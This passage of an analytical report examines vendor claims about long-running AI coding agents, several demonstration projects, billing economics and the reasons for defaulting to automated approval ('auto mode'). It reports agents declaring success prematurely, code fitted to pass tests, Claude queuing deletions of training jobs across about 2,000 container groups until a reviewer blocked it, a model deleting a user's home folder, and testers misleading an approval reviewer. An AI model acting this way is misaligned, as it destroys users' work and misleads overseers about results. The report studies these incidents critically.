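These runs were far from typical. In January 2026, only about one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes. Cursor's experience suggests that a single agent had trouble sustaining long runs. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Opus 4.5, a newer Anthropic model than Sonnet 4.5, to build a browser engine. The model lost track of the work and kept stopping to declare success. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions better, so Lin switched to them. Customers therefore couldn't expect 30 hours of work on every large project, though this one very difficult task doesn't disprove the 30-hour claim.

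The newest claims use smaller numbers. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that Codex could carry out independent workflows for "hours if needed" (Torres, 2026, *OpenAI's Rebranded Codex Promises to Work for Hours on Its Own*, citing Ars Technica). In August, Anthropic wrote that auto mode made models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks. Both claims are about what customers can do, which is more useful to them than a record from an internal test, but neither included a success rate.

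### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said on X that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". The post had over 6 million views within days, according to Goldman.

People had done a lot of work before that week. Lin had started the browser in November as a side project, and several of Lin's methods for coordinating agents had failed. In the first, agents with equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, but twenty agents worked about as fast as two or three and avoided the difficult tasks. In the final design, planning agents divided up the work and other agents did it. Lin also supplied the official web specifications and had the agents compare screenshots of their pages with reference images.

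Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that nobody could steer a run once it had started; they could only stop it. But Lin rewrote the instructions between runs as problems appeared, so Truell's "without human intervention" is accurate for one run but misleading about the project.

Cursor did not publish the cost. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

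In Lin's demonstration, the browser loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes most websites interactive, because an agent had switched off the unfinished part that handles it.

Two days after Cursor's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser's code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no instructions for building it. It added some after the criticism, and Willison then got a working browser window.

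embedding-shapes suspected that the agents had never tried to compile their code. Lin gives a more plausible explanation. When the harness required every change to be free of errors, agents crowded around each small fault and the whole system slowed down. Cursor therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors, on the assumption that other agents would soon fix them. Lin adds that such a system needs a final clean-up before release. Cursor had evidently published the browser without one.

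Other faults were harder to repair. On Hacker News, polyglotfacto, who links to the GitHub account of the developer Gregory Terzian, showed that the browser's main drawing loop implemented the web standard incorrectly. Software Improvement Group gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The firm sells the tool that produced the score, but it applies the same scale to code written by people.

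The agents also used existing libraries for JavaScript and some of the page layout, although Cursor described the browser as built "from scratch". Lin blames the instructions, which did not forbid this, and says a later run with a list of banned libraries corrected it.

embedding-shapes then built a rival browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found the result really impressive. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million in Cursor's, and displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries. It was a less ambitious project, and embedding-shapes could learn from Cursor's attempt. Still, it suggests that a person steering one agent could get a basic browser for a small fraction of the cost.

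### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the tokens cost just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's own time. Even if all 16 had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. The two weeks consisted of many short runs, with progress files and tests to carry the work from one to the next.

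Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

The agents also got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler:

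1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files.
3. If it failed, the script moved some of those files to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

Each agent could then work on a different bug. Carlini sent the agents no corrections while they worked, but in effect he used the tests to steer them.

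The finished 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most test suites. Carlini also reports that it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and that its programs were less efficient than those GCC produced with all optimizations switched off. Attempts to fix these problems often broke something else.

Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, was one of two compiler experts who examined the Claude C Compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called it a "competent textbook implementation", but thought that parts of it were written to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expected it to do badly on code outside those tests.

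Tests with random programs seemed to confirm this. The compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, then reduced the failing programs to a few lines each and had Codex fix the bugs. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each generator found no more errors.

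The compiler did better in Regehr's tests than Lattner expected, since a design that only suited its original tests would have needed many more than 11 fixes. But the bugs were basic, and the generators cover only part of the language. Regehr concludes that people who work on production compilers would not consider the compiler even a useful prototype. It had passed 99% of the tests the agents worked with, and a user who saw only that figure would not have known that it got one random program in seven wrong.

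### OpenAI's games

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex by having it build a diving game and a second version of a racing game from an earlier launch. The preparation was lighter than for the browser or the compiler. OpenAI gave the model a set of instructions for developing web games and chose generic follow-up prompts in advance, such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game", so nobody could add a detailed correction. OpenAI did not explain how a person or program decided which prompt to send at each point.

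Anyone could play the games, which shows that they ran, but not how good the code was or how easily a developer could add another track. OpenAI didn't mention the cost, the number of prompts or any failed attempts, so this is the hardest of the three projects to check.

### What is possible and what is typical

Vendors reply that demonstrations like these show what is possible rather than what users should expect. Carlini calls the compiler a "capability benchmark", meant to find out what models can barely do now so that people can prepare for what models will soon do reliably. Lin told Willison that the browser was meant to study how large numbers of agents work together, and that nobody had intended it to be usable.

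This is a good defense of the compiler, because a test that a model almost fails reveals more than one it passes easily, and Carlini had run the same test on earlier models. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not build any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could build Linux. Carlini also published the compiler's faults with the results, whereas Lin's first post about the browser called it an experiment but did not mention that the code often failed to compile.

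The defense is weaker for product announcements. Anthropic introduced the 30 hours with the words "practically speaking", on a page that recommended Sonnet 4.5 for all uses. A customer would reasonably have taken this to describe ordinary work.

The same companies were more careful in their advice to developers. When OpenAI announced the 24-hour runs, it also said that reviewing the agent's work before deploying it becomes more important as tasks get longer, and that Codex's own code reviews should not replace human ones. Carlini warned developers against treating a run of passing tests as proof that the work is finished, because it seldom is. Lin wrote that a three-week rewrite of part of Cursor's own code had passed its automatic checks but still needed careful review.

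In August, Anthropic described a long-running internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer blocked the commands. Anthropic told the story to show that auto mode works, but it also shows how much damage an unattended agent with broad access could do.

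These cautions don't contradict the claims, since an agent can work for 24 hours and still need review. But they make the claims less valuable to a buyer, who must find someone to review 24 hours of output.

### Which claims held up

The compiler claims held up best. Anthropic released the code with its full history, and outsiders who built it confirmed its abilities and most of the faults Carlini had listed. The main dispute is over Carlini's description of the compiler as "clean-room", by which he meant that the agents had no internet access. Lattner notes that parts of it closely resemble existing compilers, which the model had presumably learned from in training.

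Truell's "kind of works" was accurate, but his "from scratch" was not. The most practical result in Lin's post, which received much less attention, was that a long-running agent had made video rendering in an upcoming Cursor product 25 times faster. Cursor had merged the code and planned to release it soon.

The claims made at Devin's launch were premature rather than false. Amplifying found that 70.4% of Devin's public pull requests from late August to mid-October 2026 were merged. Cognition reported in *More Devins in More Places* (2026) that business customers' use had grown more than tenfold between January and May. But a merged pull request can be a small change, and it does not show how much help the agent had. Cognition itself said, in WWT's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, that Devin understood code like a senior engineer but carried out work like a junior one. Devin has also moved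 to newer models since 2024, so its later record does not show that the original version could do what Wu described.

The 24-hour and 30-hour claims remain unverified for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic named. Cursor's week-long run makes such durations believable, but it used many agents in a harness built for the purpose. The 2026 claims that Codex and Claude Code can work for hours are easier to accept, because single Codex runs at OpenAI already regularly lasted more than six hours. A team deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight still needs to know how often such runs produce something usable, and its own records are better evidence of that than the announcements.

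## How longer runs affect vendors' revenue and costs

When a coding agent works overnight, the billing terms determine whether the tokens it uses earn the vendor money or cost it money. Under metered billing, the customer pays for the tokens, so a longer run usually brings in more revenue. Under a flat monthly fee, the vendor bears the cost and earns nothing extra unless the user upgrades or buys more usage. Metered billing brought in almost four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But customers were complaining about their bills, and vendors were under pressure to do the same work for less.

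### The price of a three-hour run

Suppose an agent spends three hours moving an application to a new version of its framework, and the harness queries the model 400 times. Each query includes about 4,000 tokens of new material, such as test output, and the model writes about 1,000 tokens in reply. The harness also resends the earlier conversation each time, which averages 100,000 tokens because the harness summarizes it whenever it gets too long.

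Vendors charge much less for resent text because they can store (cache) the results of processing it the first time. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The example assumes that cached input costs $0.25 per million tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Charge |
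|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1.6 million | $10 | $16 |
| Cached input | 40 million | $0.25 (assumed) | $10 |
| Output | 0.4 million | $50 | $20 |
| Total | 42 million | | $46 |

The total depends on the assumed price of cached input. At $1 per million tokens, it would be $76. The example also ignores any fee for storing the cached text. Without caching, the resent text would have cost $400 instead of $10, and few people would leave such an agent running.

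A six-hour run at the same pace would cost about $92. The cost rises in proportion to the run's length only because the harness keeps summarizing the conversation. Without summaries, the conversation would keep growing, and doubling the number of queries would roughly quadruple the amount of resent text.

Time by itself costs very little. An agent uses no tokens while it waits two hours for a slow test. Anthropic charges by the hour for Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers, but according to Sacra the rate is $0.08 per active hour on top of the token charges, which would add 24 cents to the three-hour run. The choice of model affects the cost far more. New input and output cost $36 in the example, but would cost $14.40 with Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

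### The same run on a subscription

Anthropic's Max plans cost $100 or $200 a month. Suppose a subscriber on the $200 plan does the three-hour run several times a month, and serving each run costs Anthropic 40% of the metered price, or $18.40. The 40% is an assumption, since Anthropic's published compute spending also covers work other than answering customers' requests.

| Runs per month | Metered charge | Cost of serving the runs | Left over, metered billing | Left over, $200 subscription |
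|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $184 | $74 | $110 | $126 |
| 10 | $460 | $184 | $276 | $16 |
| 20 | $920 | $368 | $552 | −$168 |

With four runs a month, the vendor makes slightly more from the subscription than from metered billing. From the eleventh run on, it loses money on this subscriber, while under metered billing each further run would leave it another $27.60 after costs.

Heavy users got usage worth far more than their plans cost in the spring. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) estimated that 30 days of use would have cost $1,199.79 for Claude Code and $980.37 for Codex at metered prices. The plans cost $100 each. Willison described this as moderately heavy use, without agents running day and night. Vendors can afford some subscribers like this if enough others pay the same fee and use little.

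Usage limits also cap the loss. A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait, which costs the vendor nothing, or pay for extra usage or a larger plan. Longer runs can therefore raise revenue from subscribers too, but only from those who reach the limit and pay more.

The cost of serving a run also depends on whether the vendor has spare computers. Anthropic's contracts for computing power include minimum payments however much it uses, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If those computers would otherwise be idle at night, a subscriber's overnight run costs Anthropic at most slightly more than the electricity. If they are all in use, Anthropic has to rent more or turn away other work, possibly from a customer who pays by the token.

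Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5.0 billion on short-term supply, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would still have made an operating profit. But revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, so profit did not grow in line with the large increase in use.

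### What Anthropic's filing shows about spending

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion and its subscriptions $6.9 billion, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Subscriptions include business plans, so individual subscribers contributed less than 21% of revenue. Anthropic first filed the document on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

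Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, attributes this to customers who had started small. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. A year earlier, just over 950 customers were that large.

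Anthropic excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers from the retention figure because, it says, fixed-price plans do not show whether customers are using more or less. A subscriber who starts running an agent overnight therefore adds nothing to one of the main growth measures that Anthropic gives investors.

The filing also compares users who code with users who don't, but press summaries of this comparison differ. The fullest account is *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In the third quarter, people on Claude Enterprise plans who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Enterprise users who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. The article's summary leaves out "top 5%", so it looks as if the typical Claude Code user spends 20 times as much as other people.

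The typical difference is probably much smaller. Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 a month per developer, or two to three times $75, according to Anthropic documentation cited by VibeCodeHQ, a website about coding tools. That average dates from an earlier generation of models. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average was already $856 in April 2026.

These figures show that coding agents can bring in far more money per person than chat, but not how much of it comes from long unattended runs. A developer could also spend $1,500 a month by steering an agent all day or running several short tasks at once. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth and reports that the product's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February, but that figure also covers every way of using it.

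Anthropic also told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If every customer switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, they would need to give the agent 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but use grew enough to make up for this, and total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

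### OpenAI and Cursor

The available figures for OpenAI come from press reports and do not separate Codex from ChatGPT. Willison (2026), citing the Financial Times in August, gives annualized revenue of over $40 billion for OpenAI, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic in July. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter with an operating margin of around −122%, which means it spent about $2.22 for every dollar of revenue. Augment warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures may use different definitions.

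Willison's impression is that OpenAI has traditionally relied more on subscriptions than Anthropic has. In February, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million paying consumer subscribers. This gave OpenAI a reason to look for customers who pay by usage, and coding agents use far more tokens than chat does.

Cursor was in a different position because it resold access to models it had to pay for. If it charged a user a flat fee and paid Anthropic by the token, a longer run increased what it owed Anthropic but not what it earned from the user. Willison, citing an August 2025 VentureBeat report, writes that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $4 billion at the time.

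A company that pays a model provider for each token can pass that charge on to its users or find a cheaper model. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets others download and adapt. Cursor had to pay to run Composer but didn't pay Anthropic for its tokens, so longer runs cost Cursor less when users chose Composer than when they chose Claude.

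SpaceX bought Cursor, which is now called Grok Build, and also rents computers to Anthropic. Fried reports that Anthropic expects its rental payments to reach $3.1 billion a month. When a Grok Build customer runs a Claude model, SpaceX pays Anthropic, and some of that money may return to SpaceX as rent.

### How the terms changed

Over about a year, Anthropic and OpenAI moved much of their business use from included allowances to metered prices. In August 2025, Anthropic promised that each seat on its Enterprise plan would include enough usage for a typical workday. It later changed the plan to $20 per seat a month plus metered charges for all use, a change an Anthropic spokesperson dated to November 2025. Many customers learned of it only when they renewed their contracts. Some companies still have the older arrangement, since Anthropic's *Usage analytics for Enterprise plans* describes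 seat-based plans on which companies can buy credits beyond their allotment.

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI switched Codex from charging by the message to charging by the token on most plans, and it extended the change to existing Enterprise customers on 23 April. The old system suited people who delegated, because "rewrite the payment system" counted as one message, just as "fix this typo" did. With token pricing, the larger request costs the user more, and OpenAI no longer loses money simply because a turn is long.

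Personal plans were still a good deal, although each reduced the user's allowance according to the tokens used. In May, Anthropic raised Claude Code's usage limits after agreeing to rent computers from SpaceX. This fits the point about spare capacity, since a vendor with more computers can let subscribers run agents for longer.

At about the same time, Anthropic tried to separate automated use of its subscriptions from other use. Subscribers can start Claude Code from a script with the command "claude -p", or connect other programs to their subscription, and the agent can then work with nobody present. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* describes the change Anthropic announced in May. From 15 June, automated use would no longer draw on the heavily subsidized subscription limits. Subscribers would instead get a monthly credit of $20 to $200 to spend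 on automated use at full metered prices.

In the example above, a $200 credit would pay for four three-hour runs, and a $20 credit would cover less than half of one. Anyone who wanted more usage would have had to buy it.

The change did not take effect. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) records that Anthropic announced on 15 June that it had paused the change. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans for developers who use a separate paid access key. Scripts that use an ordinary subscription login continued to draw on the subscription's limits, so a subscriber could still run an agent from a script every night within those limits at no extra charge. Under the original change, Anthropic would have earned more from the most autonomous use of its agent, or at least lost less on it.

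### Complaints about rising bills

Companies noticed the cost of agents soon after metered pricing became common. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the agent's share of code changes to useful new features, which made the spending "harder to justify". Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences in favour of its own Copilot agent, and sources told a reporter at The Verge that the decision was partly financial.

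Willison considers these stories overblown. Uber had set its budget in 2025, before the models released that November made agents much more useful, so it could hardly have predicted the demand. Microsoft also had a competing product to promote. Willison sees customers' willingness to pay a price they find painful as a sign that the product is worth having.

Complaints also came from beyond those two companies. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor in Anthropic called companies' growing awareness of their Claude bills a risk worth monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Axios also cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported savings of less than 10% from AI. The survey covered AI in general, so it does not show whether coding agents were worth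 their price.

A bill can also grow because nobody set a limit. An AI consultant told Axios that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap employees' use of Claude (Willison, 2026). The source was anonymous and the figure is extraordinary, but metered billing does let an employee leave several expensive agents running without seeing what they cost.

Most companies still spend very little on AI compared with their total costs. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that many of the more technologically advanced Fortune 500 companies spent well under $2,000 per employee a year on AI, and that the larger sums were mostly in engineering and data science. So the pressure to cut bills probably comes from the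 departments that use agents heavily.

Some of those customers responded by choosing models more carefully. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that companies were looking into cheaper models and deciding which tokens to use for which tasks. By August, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic's best model struggled to attract users while cheaper tools did well. OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6.

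Vendors have responded in two ways. The first is to help customers see what they are paying for. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes a console where managers can check the cost per commit (a saved set of code changes) and an estimate of the productivity gained. The estimate relies on inputs that managers can adjust, so its accuracy depends on their assumptions. Commits, like pull requests, are easy to split, so the cost per commit can fall even when the amount of work stays the same.

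The second is to make each task cheaper. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organizations had already cut back because of consumption costs, and predicted that Anthropic would prioritize cost efficiency in Claude Code over new capabilities in the near term. The 40% reduction with Opus 5.5 fits the predicted focus on cost efficiency.

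A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because some models use more tokens than others. The same text can also count as more tokens in a newer model. Willison estimated that Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 once the change in token counting was included. Customers therefore need to compare the cost of finished tasks, including failed attempts.

### When more autonomy brings in more revenue

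For a customer on metered billing, the vendor's revenue is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task and the price per token. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks a month at $46 each, or $4,600 in total. A new model then cuts the cost of a task by 40%, to $27.60, and needs less supervision. If the team now delegates 200 tasks, its bill rises to $5,520. If it delegates only 150, the bill falls to $4,140, although the agent does more work on its own than before. If the team has a fixed budget of $4,600, it can delegate 166 tasks and the vendor earns nothing extra.

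More autonomy doesn't always use more tokens for the same task. In the SWE-INTERACT tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, giving an agent its requirements one at a time cost more than twice as much as giving it all of them at the start. A user who steers an agent through many corrections may therefore bring in more metered revenue than one who writes a good specification and lets the agent work alone. Delegation brings in more revenue when it leads people to attempt larger tasks or run more agents at once.

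Vendors that charge by usage also earn money from failed runs, at least at first. An agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts needs about 1.4 attempts per finished task, which would raise the average cost of a finished task in the first example from $46 to about $66. On a subscription, the vendor would pay for the extra attempts until the user reached the limit.

However, a vendor that let agents waste tokens would risk losing metered customers. Lorica points out that many large customers can reduce their spending without waiting for a contract to end. Customers also change models readily, as models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic has signed computing contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September. It has to keep customers for years to pay for these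 commitments, so a few months of inflated bills would not help much if those customers then moved to a cheaper agent.

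## Competing explanations of vendors' design choices

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for customers on flat-fee plans, but left it optional for those who mostly pay by the token. A company that mainly wanted to sell more tokens would probably have started with the customers who pay for them. There are four other possible explanations for the move toward longer unattended work. Customers may be asking for it, an automated reviewer may be safer than a person who approves actions out of habit, AI companies may be building what their own researchers need, or each vendor may be copying what its rivals do better. There is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI built these features partly for themselves, but this does not fully explain why Anthropic made auto mode the default for flat-fee customers.

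### What each explanation predicts

Customers who pay by usage bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. If a vendor designs its agent to sell more tokens, we would expect the vendor to remove interruptions for these customers first, charge them for the reviewer's tokens as well, and be slow to make tasks cheaper.

The best evidence of customer demand is that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June started with permission checks off. Cat Wu of Anthropic also told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that people really dislike it when the agent finishes two parts of a job out of five and asks whether to continue, and that the team was writing tests to catch this. If demand explains vendors' design choices, customers who have a choice should pick the more autonomous setting and keep it. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto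 mode the default for all 550 of its employees while the mode was still optional, though vendors naturally name the customers who liked a feature.

OpenAI makes the safety argument most bluntly. "Approval friction harms security," Trębacz and colleagues wrote, because frustrated users switch the protections off. In July, for example, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users ran Codex with full access and without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. If safety is the reason for vendors' design choices, a vendor should try hardest to reach people who have turned the checks off, and should not remove other chances to catch mistakes at the same time.

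If the companies are building for their own researchers, employees should have the feature well before customers do, and it should suit AI development, such as experiments that run overnight.

Vendors copy each other. When xAI published the code of its Grok Build terminal agent in July, Willison found tools for editing and searching files that xAI had taken from Codex and another agent, OpenCode, apparently as their licences allow. Those tools have little to do with autonomy, but vendors also released automated reviewers close together. OpenAI released its reviewer 30 days after Anthropic previewed auto mode, and Cursor followed about five weeks later. OpenAI may have started work before Anthropic's preview, but a month is also long enough to copy a feature. Wu told Willison that the time between having an idea and building it had fallen from 6–12 months to perhaps a week. If copying also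 explains the defaults, we would expect a vendor to change its own soon after a rival does.

### Who got auto mode first

Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who got it | How they mostly pay |
|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's employees | They don't |
| 24 March | Team customers, as an optional preview | Flat fee |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team customers, as the default | Flat fee |
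| By 24 November | Everyone else, as the default | By the token |

Anthropic said it was delaying the change for the last group to give administrators time to review it. It planned to finish in about a month, and then to stop charging those customers for the reviewer's tokens too. When it extended auto mode to most other Claude apps in late October, it again began with Pro, Max and Team, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before extending it to them.

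If Anthropic mainly wanted to sell tokens, delaying auto mode worked against that goal. Its metered revenue in the third quarter was roughly $146 million a day, assuming metered use made up the same share of total revenue as in the first nine months. If auto mode had raised metered use by only 1%, each day of delay would have cost about $1.5 million in revenue.

Anthropic first gave the new default to customers whose extra tokens earned it nothing until they reached a usage limit. It also stopped charging them for the reviewer during a quarter when, according to Rijo, it was paying heavily for short-term computing power.

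However, a vendor might have chosen the same order whatever its motive. A subscriber who dislikes auto mode can leave it by pressing Shift+Tab, while a large company may need weeks to decide what an agent may do without permission. According to Fried, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Upsetting one of them could have cost more than a few months of extra token sales. Anthropic also had partners to consult, since nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

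Team plans also have administrators, but they got only a week's notice, so administrators' need for notice doesn't fully explain the timing. Anthropic may have judged that smaller customers needed less time or were less able to object.

The order would also suit a company that wanted its subscribers to use the agent more, reach their limits sooner and pay for more. If this was the aim, more subscribers should have upgraded after 14 August than before. Dropping the charge for the reviewer works slightly against this aim, since subscribers presumably reach their limits a little later.

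The safety explanation only partly fits the August change. The people switched automatically were mostly still answering prompts. Anthropic had said it built auto mode for people who chose to bypass all checks, yet those people kept their setting unless they agreed to change it. Anthropic may have been respecting their choice, and its own test suggested that prompts did little to protect the people who were still answering them.

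Safety less easily explains why auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification. This makes runs longer without making any command safer. This choice fits better with the complaints Wu described, or with a wish for longer runs for their own sake.

Customer demand does not fully explain the new default either. Anyone who wanted auto mode could already turn it on, so the change affected only people who hadn't. Many of them may never have looked at the settings and may have welcomed the change. The share who later switched back to Manual mode would be a good measure of how many did not welcome it.

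Copying explains vendors' features better than it explains their defaults. Anthropic might have been following Cursor, which had recommended its own reviewer to new users since May. But OpenAI had at least as much reason to follow Anthropic, and OpenAI still recommended manual approval for most tasks in September.

### What the product teams say

According to Wu, the Claude Code team releases features first to all of Anthropic's employees and some early customers. The team offers a feature to the public only after it reaches a set number of active users and enough of them keep using it. Willison admitted to mostly using Claude Code with the checks off, and asked how employees run it safely. "Why not auto mode?" Wu replied, adding that almost everyone at Anthropic used it. Wu cited both safety and longer runs as reasons, calling auto mode the best way to do long-running work safely.

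Shihipar gave a more commercial reason, saying that auto mode is why Claude Tag works so well. Claude Tag is an agent that several people can share in Slack, and it can start work without being asked, for example when a bug report arrives. It would be much less useful if it had to wait for approval of each command. By July, Claude Tag was producing 65% of the pull requests that Anthropic's product engineers merged. Anthropic therefore had reason to improve auto mode even if doing so didn't increase anyone's use of Claude Code.

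The Claude Code team has also kept a separate tool for editing files, which slows the agent down but is there mainly to show users each change and ask for their approval. Wu said many new users still like this step, although the team could probably remove the tool for people in auto mode. This fits the demand explanation well, because a team that only wanted longer runs would have little reason to keep the tool.

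OpenAI's staff have explained why they built Auto-review, but less clearly why it isn't the default. Trębacz and colleagues called it "a safer default" and hoped that agents would eventually have the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026. They also reported that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. That may be why OpenAI continued to recommend manual approval.

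None of these people mentioned selling more tokens, but few product managers would give that reason in public. Their descriptions of how they work are more useful, because they are specific and colleagues could contradict them. For example, the Claude Code team tests new features by looking at active users and retention. These are ordinary measures of whether people like a feature, but both tend to rise when people use the product more, and metered revenue tends to rise with them. So the team could make Claude Code use more tokens without anyone there intending to.

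### The labs as users of their own agents

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI, researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the model's training and to study how its behavior differed from that of earlier models. Engineers used it to learn why the harness was reusing too little cached text. During the launch, the model helped adjust the number of processors in use as demand changed. In each case people used the agent as a tool, so "creating itself" is a generous description. These tasks are also the kind of long technical work that vendors now encourage customers to delegate.

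Employees at both companies also use automated review heavily. By August, auto mode was the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. At OpenAI, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of employees' tokens in the Codex desktop app by the end of April, a week after its public release. A few people with very long sessions could account for most of those tokens, so most employees may not have switched.

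Anthropic's S-1 filing shows how much the company relies on its own product. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports that the value of internal Claude use at list prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, passing the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock compensation, in April. Anthropic does not pay list prices, so the figure reflects how much employees use Claude rather than what it costs the company.

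Anthropic told investors that this internal use speeds up its development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI develop better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, but a company with this plan would want agents that can work overnight even if no customers paid for them.

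Anthropic's employees help decide which features are good enough to release, and because they use Claude without paying list prices for tokens, they may like a feature that many customers would find too expensive. An engineer at Anthropic can start five agents in the evening and throw away four of the results. A customer who did the same with the three-hour run from the earlier example would pay about $230 for one useful result.

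But the labs' own needs can't explain the whole trend. Cursor mainly sold a code editor and had to pay other companies for many of the models it offered, yet it moved its users toward automated review in May, before Anthropic changed its default. Competition and customer demand more likely explain Cursor's move. Internal use helps explain why Anthropic's auto mode existed and worked well by August, but Anthropic could have kept it as an option for customers instead of making it the default.

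### Why the design does not reveal the motive

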